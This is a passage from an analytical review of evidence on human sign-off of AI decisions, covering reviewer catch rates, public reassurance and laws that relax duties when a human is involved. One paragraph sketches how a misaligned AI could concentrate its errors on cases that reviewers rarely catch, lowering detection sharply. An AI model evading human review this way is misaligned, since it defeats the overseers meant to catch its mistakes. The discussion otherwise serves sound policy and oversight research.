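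Experiments on newer AI show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace.

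Organisations often adopt an AI because it outperforms their staff, but in those cases giving a human the final say has tended to lower performance. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that human sign-off provides weak protection, if protection means average accuracy.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students (over a third were students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96 percent accuracy in validation. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally zero.

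In the first block, the physicians scored 81 percent, nine points below the AI they were supervising. Even if they never caught its one error, they must have overturned about 10 percent of its correct recommendations. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong, so the physicians' score of 58 percent is also the share of errors they caught.

That is 58 points better than the AI alone, but still a bad result, since a coin toss would have scored 50. Half of the physicians classified each sound before seeing the AI's recommendation, and in the last three blocks, scores after the advice were lower than this unaided baseline. Comparing human plus AI with the AI alone would have made human review look harmful when the AI was good and very valuable when it had failed completely. Schlicker and colleagues propose a second test, that a human with AI should do no worse than a human without it,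 which the physicians failed as soon as the AI deteriorated.

Few participants realised that anything had gone wrong. Afterwards, 12.5 percent mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability, and 37.5 percent did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. The mismatch may have confused participants as well as warned them, although unaided accuracy did not fall significantly.

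Radiologists did worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Readers at every level of experience got about 80 percent of the ratings right when the suggestions were correct, but experience made a large difference when they were wrong. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) summarises earlier mammography research with older software, which found higher catch rates among experienced physicians.

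| Reviewers and task | Wrong outputs they corrected | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 20% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Moderately experienced radiologists, mammograms | 25% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 46% | *Augmentation or erosion?* |
| Experienced physicians, mammograms, older software | 52–67% | *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* |
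| Physicians and students, heart sounds, last block | 58% (guessing gives 50%) | Schlicker and colleagues |
| Participants classifying birds | at least 63% | Vaccaro and colleagues |

Every one of these groups caught some errors. Under the break-even rule, a catch rate of 46 percent offsets a rise of more than 80 percent in the AI's errors, and a catch rate of 20 percent offsets a rise of 25 percent. These figures don't account for correct outputs that reviewers make wrong. But the catch rates are too low to rely on review to stop nearly all errors. They also vary so much within a single task that knowing a radiologist checks every scan is of little use without knowing which radiologist it is.

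The best-known evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a working child-welfare hotline. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call workers often overrode erroneous risk scores. In-Mind, which is otherwise sceptical about oversight, cites the paper as a promising example. The finding deserves weight because the workers were handling real cases. They could also compare the score with the caller's account, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound trial had little to go on beyond the recording. Catch rates should be higher wherever reviewers have information that the system lacks, though an override only counts as a catch if the new decision is better than the AI's.

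### Why errors get past reviewers

When errors are rare, deferring to the AI is often sensible. If DocBot's accuracy rises to 98 percent and the doctor's stays at 80, they disagree about 212 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor is right about only 16 of them. A doctor who learns this from experience will stop overriding DocBot, which is better for his patients on average but means he catches none of DocBot's errors. By the same arithmetic, people who classify 81 percent of birds correctly are right in about 61 percent of their disagreements with an AI that is 73 percent accurate, which may be why they gained from overriding it.

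Staying attentive is a separate problem. Schlicker and colleagues note that spotting a malfunction takes sustained vigilance, which is hard to keep up when a system has so far performed flawlessly. The experiments barely test this, because their AIs err so often. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30 percent of the AI's later suggestions were wrong. If an AI errs in 1 percent of cases, a physician who hears 40 recordings will usually encounter no errors, and a researcher would need about 2,000 recordings per physician to observe 20 errors. The catch rates in the table therefore come from much worse systems than most organisations would knowingly deploy, and reviewers may well catch a smaller share of the errors that good systems make.

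Plausible errors are hard to catch because a recommendation that reads "abnormal" looks the same whether or not it is correct, so the reviewer has to redo the work to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent text from generative AI makes errors even harder to catch, but found no study that tested this directly.

Reviewers also let through errors they could see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. Each teacher then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

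A teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points off. For harsh marks, teachers ended up 1.4 points off on average if they thought a colleague had given the mark, and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label at 0.3 points, or 22 percent. For lenient marks, teachers were almost two points off and the label made no significant difference. So teachers did defer more to a harsh AI, apparently because they thought it competent, but most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. About half of a three-point mistake survived even when a colleague had supposedly made it and the correct answer was on the page. (No real student's mark depended on the result, so teachers may have taken less care than usual.)

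The extra deference to harsh AI marks was strongest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain. Employers who choose reviewers for their ease with AI may therefore be choosing people who are more likely to defer to it.

Time pressure should lower catch rates further, since it limits how many outputs a reviewer can check properly. Suppose a full check takes four minutes and finds 60 percent of errors, while a glance finds none. A caseworker with an average of 84 seconds per file can fully check 35 percent of her files, so she catches 21 percent of errors overall. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in clinics, but they did not vary any of these, and the physicians in their study could replay each recording as often as they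 liked.

### Judging first, warnings and feedback

A popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they think about the case for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help and assigned half of their physicians to it, but it did not improve performance overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first scored 52 percent, and those who saw the recommendation first scored 65 percent. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so this gap is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

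The physicians' confidence ratings suggest a reason. Those who judged first remained about as accurate before seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence in those first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians, who had been told the AI was 96 percent accurate, took disagreements with it as evidence that they themselves were wrong. Judging first may still be worth the extra time because it might preserve diagnostic skill, and it leaves a record of how often reviewers give up a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

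In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. People who read that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than people who read that it was right 80 percent of the time. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In a third, people who had the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. Warnings take little effort to add, so they are worth having, but in these experiments they only reduced the damage from a flawed AI.

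Telling physicians how their decisions turned out did not stop many of them from following mistaken AI advice, even in a setting where this feedback should have helped. *Doctors continued to trust mistaken AI prompts despite recovery data* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian-language news report, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 physicians. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, while an AI sorted fictional patients by how well they were likely to respond. After each decision, the physicians learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the AI's sorting when the outcomes contradicted it, and in one of the experiments they failed to recognise that the drug had no effect.

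Evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 one, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but larger gains don't necessarily mean that people caught more errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task. These comparisons are exploratory because experiments that differ in one feature tend to differ in others. If the finding about separate parts holds up, it favours giving people the parts they do well over asking them to approve the finished output.

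### Errors that lean one way

Most of these experiments involve isolated mistakes. A misaligned system would be wrong in a consistent direction, and the closest large test of such errors concerns discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs seeking jobs or loans. Some had no AI help, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

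Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They had favoured women without AI but favoured men with the generic AI, whose advice also made them less likely to choose Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues report algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, although this result resembles automation bias, the opposite tendency. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. The Commission's summaries are both accurate but stress different findings. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed biased advice as readily as fair advice. Participants very probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have alone, because they ignored most of its advice, but its modest influence on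 many decisions was still enough to reverse the overall direction of their bias. If an AI changes 5 in every 100 choices from a woman to a man, 500 women lose out over 10,000 choices, even though no single file looks odd.

Participants knew about the bias, so detecting it was not the only difficulty. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI in every case. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override. A reviewer may therefore recognise a systematic error but have no reason, or no clear permission, to correct it.

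Long exposure to an AI could make reviewers even worse at catching its errors. The AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments always erred in the same direction, and in an earlier study of theirs, people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they had stopped using it. If that happens at work, reviewers' judgement will drift towards the system's, and they will catch a smaller share of its characteristic errors over time.

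None of these AIs chose its errors to avoid detection. Researchers could easily imitate some of this behaviour by finding the heart sounds that physicians most often misjudge unaided and putting all of the AI's errors there. Suppose cases are evenly split between easy and hard, and reviewers catch 80 percent of errors on the easy ones and 10 percent on the hard ones. They would catch 45 percent of errors placed at random, but only 10 percent if the AI erred only on hard cases.

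## Experiments and surveys on whether human sign-off reassures people

Critics of sign-off also claim that it reassures people more than it should. Researchers have run a fair number of experiments on whether involving a human raises people's confidence, with mixed results. They have done very little research on whether the extra confidence is deserved.

### Humans who decide and humans who check

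Naomi Aoki, of the University of Tokyo, reported an often-cited positive result in *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021). Her online experiment in Japan concerned AI that helps to draw up nursing care plans. Some participants read an assurance that humans would keep control of the decisions. They trusted the AI significantly more than participants who read no such assurance, according to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on trust. (A statistically significant rise need not be a large one.)

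Aoki measured initial trust, which Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* as trust before people have any dealings with the system. Her result therefore describes how people react to an announcement. A family that has lived with a poor care plan for six months may feel differently about the humans in the loop.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found no such effect in two experiments with 1,050 and 1,230 participants. Everyone read the same four exchanges between a patient and an online health service, on topics such as giving up smoking. Only the supposed source of the answers varied: a doctor, an AI, or both together. In the first experiment, people rated the doctor's answers as more reliable and more empathetic than the AI's, by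 a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. They rated answers from the doctor and AI together no higher than the AI's. With 350 people in each group, a true gain of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation is unlikely.

In the second experiment, participants were also less willing to follow advice when the label said AI had a part in it. Adding a doctor to the label did not restore the trust lost by mentioning AI. The joint label was accurate for every answer, since ChatGPT drafted them all and a physician checked them. In-Mind cites this paper as evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part, but the results don't support that claim.

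People may see an AI with human involvement as mostly AI. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025), participants rated a medical adviser on a scale where lower numbers meant closer to an autonomous AI. The fully autonomous AI scored 2.7, the AI with human involvement 3.2 and the human physician 5.5.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also found that adding a human checker did not make a decision procedure seem fairer. Their 267 participants read about a customer whose bank had turned down a loan application. Some read that the bank's system decided alone, others that a bank employee reviewed cases in which the system had low confidence. The data were about seven times more likely if the employee's oversight had no effect on perceived fairness than if it had one. A right to appeal did make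 the procedure seem much fairer. It helped about as much when the original system would reconsider the case with new information as when a different human would decide it afresh.

Two years later, some of the same researchers got a strong positive result. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) described a city that detects illegal holiday rentals with an AI system modelled on one that Amsterdam had proposed. In one version, the AI's output triggers a warning letter to the owner. In the other, a civil servant looks at the output and uses her own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. The 223 participants thought the decision-maker much more able and principled when it included the civil servant, and rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale. Average ratings for benevolence were also higher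 with the civil servant but still negative, at −0.5 compared with −1.7 without her, on a scale from −3 to 3.

The civil servant decides, whereas the bank employee only checks. Yurrita and colleagues draw much the same distinction when discussing earlier experiments by Nagtegaal and by Wang and colleagues, and it fits most of the results.

| Experiment | The human's role, as participants read it | Effect compared with AI alone |
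| --- | --- | --- |
| Aoki, care plans | Humans keep control of the decision | More trust |
| Yurrita and colleagues (2025), holiday rentals | Civil servant decides after seeing the AI's output | Process seems fairer |
| Nagtegaal, decisions about public employees | Human evaluates the AI's output | Fairer for simple tasks; for complex ones, only when people saw the options side by side |
| Yurrita and colleagues (2023), loans | Employee checks low-confidence cases | None found |
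| Wang and colleagues | Human supervises every decision | None found |
| Reis and colleagues, medical advice | Doctor revises and supplements the AI's answers | None found |

If the pattern is real, an organisation gains little trust by describing sign-off as a check on its AI, and more by describing the same sign-off as a human decision. The Home Office uses the more reassuring description when it states that the final decision always rests with the caseworker, which would be true even if the caseworker accepted every recommendation. But the six experiments differ in country, topic and measure, so they can't establish that the pattern is real. Testing it would require describing the same review to some people as a check and to others as a decision.

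Where human involvement in AI decisions reassures people, it does so compared with a process that has no human in it. Adding AI to a human's work can have the opposite effect. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated doctors who did or didn't use AI. Their willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points for a doctor with no mention of AI, 3.32 if she used it for administration and 3.16 if she used it for diagnosis. A hospital that moves from doctors alone to doctors with AI should therefore expect to lose some trust, even though a doctor remains in charge.

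### What the public asks for

Surveys show a stronger demand for human involvement than these experiments suggest. *Acceptance of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises a German survey in which 41 percent of respondents agreed with using AI on its own to diagnose melanoma and 94 percent agreed with using it to support doctors, so at least 53 percent accepted the AI only with a doctor. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, cite British survey evidence that people strongly prefer to have AI recommend and an official decide. In their own survey of the UK and Japan, people were fairly open to AI in routine administration but less so for complex or discretionary decisions.

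Part of the gap probably comes from whether people see both options or only one. When the options appear together, people will notice that only one includes a human. In Nagtegaal's experiment, the preference for human-AI decisions on complex tasks appeared only in the side-by-side version. In-Mind likewise asks readers to choose between hospitals with and without doctors who check DocBot. Real patients usually face a single arrangement, so experiments that show each group only one are closer to their situation. The surveys are a better guide to how voters would choose between two policies.

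People may also want more than sign-off gives them. After rating the loan procedure, 75 of the 267 participants in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment asked for more human involvement, whether or not their scenario already included the bank employee. Some wanted Kim to be able to talk to a person, and 13 said that a human should always make the final decision. Others saw advantages in the machine, with 47 mentioning speed and 39 the removal of human bias. Likewise, AI as "support for doctors" suggests a doctor who makes the diagnosis with the AI's help. A hospital that cited the 94 percent to defend a doctor who quickly approves AI diagnoses would be defending something different from what people said they wanted.

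### What people expect a human to add

Markus Langer and his co-authors discuss in In-Mind why human involvement might make people trust an AI more. The most obvious reason is that people expect the human to correct errors, which a nominal reviewer by definition cannot do. *Community perspectives on health AI* (2026) describes public deliberations in which one participant wanted a human there "just catching little mistakes" because AI wasn't fully reliable yet.

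People also expect to be able to argue with a human and ask her for reasons. Arguing is no use if she has as little authority as the clerk at the motor vehicle office, and a doctor's explanation of DocBot's diagnosis will be a guess if she understands it no better than the patient does. An organisation could meet these expectations in other ways, for instance by letting people appeal to someone who does have authority.

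Accountability is harder to judge. Parents of chronically ill children in *Between Hope and Skepticism* (2026) expected a clinician to interpret their child's situation and take responsibility for serious decisions. Workshop participants in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (2025) said that human oversight added reassurance and accountability. A nominal reviewer does provide some accountability, because her name is on the decision and her employer can discipline her if it goes wrong. But she can't compensate the patient much, and if blaming her protects the developer, the patient may be worse off than if nobody had signed.

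Familiarity is the only thing a purely symbolic human can fully provide. In-Mind compares such a human to the picture of a credit card that appears on a phone during a payment. The picture makes paying by phone feel like paying by card, without requiring the phone's owner to believe anything false about how the payment works.

These reasons are hard to separate, but the holiday-rental experiment offers some tentative evidence. The gain in perceived fairness was associated with beliefs that the decision-maker was able and had integrity, while perceived benevolence had no significant effect of its own. This may suggest that people rely on the human to be good at the job, which is where nominal review falls short. But the evidence is correlational, so participants who found the process fair for some other reason may have rated the decision-maker more highly as a result.

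### Whether trust follows the quality of the review

An experiment can show that trust is unwarranted only if it varies how good the review is as well as whether it takes place. Such experiments are very rare. The six experiments in the table compare processes with and without a human, but none compares a reviewer who catches many errors with one who catches few.

*Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes an experiment that comes fairly close to testing whether nominal sign-off reassures people. Participants were less averse to an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its results, even minimally, so a token amount of control may be enough to reassure them. But they held the control themselves and could see how little it was, whereas a patient has to guess how much control the doctor has.

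Researchers could run a simple, direct test by describing the same diagnostic AI to four groups of patients. One group would be told nothing about doctors, and another only that a doctor reviews every result. The third would also be told that the doctor catches 20 percent of the AI's errors, and the fourth that she catches 80 percent. Suppose the true figure is 20 percent. If patients told only about the review trust the system as much as the 80 percent group does, they are falsely assured. If they trust it only as much as the 20 percent group does, they have guessed right, and the critics are wrong about them.

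Researchers could run an even cheaper version by asking people to estimate how many of 100 AI errors a radiologist would catch. They could then compare the estimates with the catch rates from Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment.

The existing experiments do support the weaker conclusion that trust based on an assurance of human control can't vary with how well humans use that control. An assurance like the one Aoki's participants read doesn't indicate the quality of the review, so an agency with a nominal reviewer could print the same words and should expect roughly the same rise in trust as an agency with an excellent one. That trust may still be about right on average, if people assume that reviewers are mediocre. But where the reviewer prevents no harm at all, any confidence that people gain from expecting her to catch errors is false assurance, even if the gain is small.

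People respond to better evidence when they have it. MLO's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults in which trust in medical AI rose with its performance, regulatory approval and a clinician's involvement. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a preregistered experiment, people found advice more credible when it was attributed to a licensed nurse than to AI, but the content of the advice mattered more. They preferred intuitive recommendations from every source. This preference doesn't prove good judgement, because sound medical advice can be counterintuitive, but the stronger effect of content limits how much a human label can achieve by itself.

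### Firms and regulators

Patients seldom decide how much testing an AI system gets. The firms that buy it and the regulators that supervise it have far more say, but researchers know much less about what reassures them than about what reassures patients.

*Checking, checking* (Sandle, 2026) concludes from recent survey findings that organisations should not treat human oversight as a guaranteed safeguard, which suggests that some firms do. But we can't infer anything about incentives without knowing how many firms rely on their reviewers in this way and what else they would have paid for, because a manager who overrates her reviewers may still commission every test she would have commissioned without them.

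Managers should also be harder to fool than patients, because they set the reviewers' workload and can count how often reviewers reject an output. But some may advertise reviewers they know are ineffective, and a survey asking about "confidence in human oversight" could not distinguish this humanwashing from an honest mistake. Purchasing decisions would be more informative. Researchers could offer hospital buyers a diagnostic tool, tell half of them that doctors will sign off on its results, and count how many in each half ask for a trial on their own patients before buying.

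Data protection regulators, at least in Europe, are openly suspicious of human review and do not seem reassured by a human's presence alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions and is not a "procedural formality, or symbolic gesture". The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) offers organisations a tool for working out when human intervention could be meaningful. The authority discussed the tool with its counterparts elsewhere in Europe.

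Enforcement may differ from published guidance. A regulator with few technical staff might reasonably start with systems that involve no human, and never reach the others. No experiment on regulators seems to exist, but researchers could give inspectors matched files on the same system, with and without a named reviewer, and compare the test results they ask for.

A list of roles that people may expect a human in the loop to play, from a workshop at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, includes signalling that "some kind of regulatory work has been done". Someone who read a reviewer's presence that way would infer that others had already tested the system. This would discourage further testing more directly than a general feeling of trust. An experiment might look for this inference, but nobody has measured how common it is.

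### Greater use and less testing

Nearly all of these studies measure trust, perceived fairness or willingness to use AI, and none measures whether people want less testing. A patient may agree to an AI diagnosis only because a doctor will review it, and still insist that the hospital test the system on past cases first.

The closest evidence is another result from the loan experiment. Yurrita and colleagues found that the bank employee's involvement didn't change how much a right of appeal added to perceived fairness. The data were about 13 times more likely if there was no such interaction than if there was one. People therefore did not treat human oversight as a replacement for another safeguard. This counts somewhat against the critics, but an appeal is not a test of the system, and oversight that hadn't reassured people could hardly have replaced another safeguard. (In exploratory analyses,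 oversight did affect how much voice and influence people thought an appeal gave Kim.) A survey like the American one could address testing by checking whether regulatory approval matters less to people when a clinician accompanies the AI.

Reassurance can also increase harm without reducing testing, because it leads more people to use the system, as In-Mind warns. Suppose that the German figures of 41 and 94 percent are rates of use, that an AI would harm 1 patient in 100, and that its reviewer catches one error in ten. Out of 1,000 patients, 410 would use the AI on its own and about 4 would be harmed. With a doctor signing off, 940 would use it and 8 or 9 would be harmed, although each patient would be slightly safer than with the AI alone. Whether the extra 530 patients are worse off depends on the care they would otherwise have had. If they would have seen unaided doctors who harm 2 patients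 in 100, the false assurance more than halves their risk by leading them to use the reviewed AI instead.

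## Laws that lift duties when a human is involved

If legislators overestimate human reviewers and exempt reviewed systems from testing, a firm has a reason to skip the tests even when it judges its own reviewers accurately. Suppose a hypothetical law requires a £50,000 audit each year for systems that decide automatically, but not for systems whose outputs a person approves. A firm that can hire a clerk to approve outputs for £20,000 a year saves £30,000 by avoiding the audit, regardless of how many errors the clerk catches.

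Some real laws come close to this, but in several of them the duty that lapses has little to do with testing. One of the clearest examples never took effect.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green looked for official texts that mandate or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. He searched for recent legislation on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and collected documents about two controversial American cases: risk assessments in criminal justice, and a tool that screens reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He kept 41 documents, of which 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned the two American cases. He read each for its central principle, without fixing categories in advance, and identified three approaches.

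| Approach | Documents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection law |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on government use of facial recognition |

The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide, because the survey was not a random sample. Ten of the 14 documents that emphasise discretion are in it only because Green searched for material on the two American cases.

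Green's first criticism is that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. Restrictions on solely automated decisions rarely apply in courts or child welfare, where a human already has the final say, and agencies elsewhere can technically avoid them with any nominal human involvement. Where officials have real discretion, they often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. None of the policies precisely defines "meaningful" input, but they suggest that a reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand the algorithm, and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that each of these conditions either fails to improve decisions or is extremely hard to achieve.

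This is somewhat harsher than the experiments on catch rates justify, and Green only briefly mentions the Allegheny County hotline workers who often overrode erroneous scores. But his claim that a legislator can't assume a high catch rate is well supported.

Green's second criticism is that oversight policies legitimise faulty algorithms. They give legislators and the public a false sense of security and move blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it required written warnings to accompany the scores. One warning was that nobody had yet completed a study validating the tool on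 Wisconsin's population.

The court knew that a specific piece of verification was missing. It could have made the study a condition of using the tool, but it told judges about the gap and relied on them to allow for it. A judge can't work out from a single defendant how COMPAS performs across the state. The court then upheld the sentence on the ground that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If it may only inform sentences that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

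*Loomis* is good evidence that an institution can accept a judge's discretion in place of proof that a tool works. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because we don't know what the court would have done if sentencing judges had not been involved. It might have demanded the validation study or banned the tool, and Wisconsin might have commissioned the study later anyway.

The Austrian employment service gives Green a second illustration. It praised its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, and when critics objected, it described the same algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that a human must review. In Detroit, after police arrested a man on the strength of a false facial-recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police chief did too. Green argues that the chief and the vendors deserved more of the blame, because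 they had chosen a technology with known weaknesses on Black faces for a city where most residents are Black. These cases show how vendors and agencies use a human's involvement to deflect criticism. Green doesn't compare how much testing agencies do with and without oversight policies, so the claim that scrutiny falls remains an inference. (His own proposal would make agencies publish evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.)

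### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The most influential law of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions that other laws authorise and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, state her case and contest the result. It must also give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

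These duties no longer apply if a human takes part in the decision, but almost none of them is a duty to test. The GDPR's preamble calls for sound statistical procedures and measures to keep errors low, but it isn't binding by itself. The duty closest to verification is the impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that an organisation must complete before it starts certain kinds of processing. It covers systematic evaluation of people "based on automated processing", without the word "solely". A bank that adds a loan officer to its scoring system may therefore avoid some objections and requests for explanation, but it still has to assess the risks.

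Regulators said early on that a nominal human reviewer does not exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 required oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The UK's ICO wrote in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubber-stamped' it", as Green records. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put a similar test into British law, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The act also relaxed the restrictions on most solely automated decisions, so British firms now have less to gain from a nominal reviewer.

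The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned that the applicant's protection would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA, having made no decision, would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

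After this judgment, a loan officer's signature does not protect the scoring company if she mostly follows the score. The duties fall on the company that built the system and can address its errors, which is where the economic models suggest they should often fall. But a national court still has to establish how strongly the lender relied on the score, which is difficult if the lender keeps no record of its overrides.

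Dutch courts have examined the reviewers themselves. Uber had deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted its claim that staff reviewed such cases. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that part of the ruling, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or how well qualified they were, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers.

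Uber used human review as a legal defence, but the case doesn't show that it hired the reviewers for that purpose. They may already have been checking for fraud. Green suggests only that provisions like Article 22 "may create an incentive" to add superficial oversight, and no study seems to have measured how many firms have responded to that incentive. A researcher could look for firms that introduced human approval shortly before May 2018, especially for decisions just serious enough for Article 22 to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a rewording of the article that keeps the word "solely".

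European and British guidance also warns that a process may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the algorithm. Green objects that this possible test for token reviewers rewards disagreement whether or not it improves decisions. If an AI errs in 2 of every 100 cases, a reviewer who overturns 10 of those 100 outputs must overturn at least 8 correct ones. A firm that wants a respectable-looking override rate could reach 10% without catching any errors.

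### Liability for harm done through a human's decision

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order a developer or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. In some circumstances, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

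The proposal left out harm caused by a "human assessment followed by a human act or omission", where the AI only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that a claimant can trace such harm to the person who acted, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI. That is true of a claim against the person who acted, but much less true of a claim against the developer. A patient whose doctor followed bad advice from an AI may know exactly what the doctor did and still need the developer's test records to show that the developer was careless.

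Under this proposal, a developer could have reduced its legal exposure by selling a system as advice for a human to approve. This is a clear example of how sign-off can weaken the incentive to test, but no firm could exploit the gap because the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so that October.

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act or omission also contributed. The directive includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defective diagnostic tool and a careless doctor together harm a patient, the doctor's approval doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not a wrongly refused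 job or loan. In those cases, a human decision-maker may still shield the developer from liability.

American law gives developers more freedom. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) distinguishes several reasons for having a human in the loop. Some products can't work without one, and others need a supervisor to step in when they malfunction. But a company may also use the human to absorb liability or reduce its regulatory obligations. In the worst case, she argues, the human's presence prevents any real examination of whether the technology is safe.

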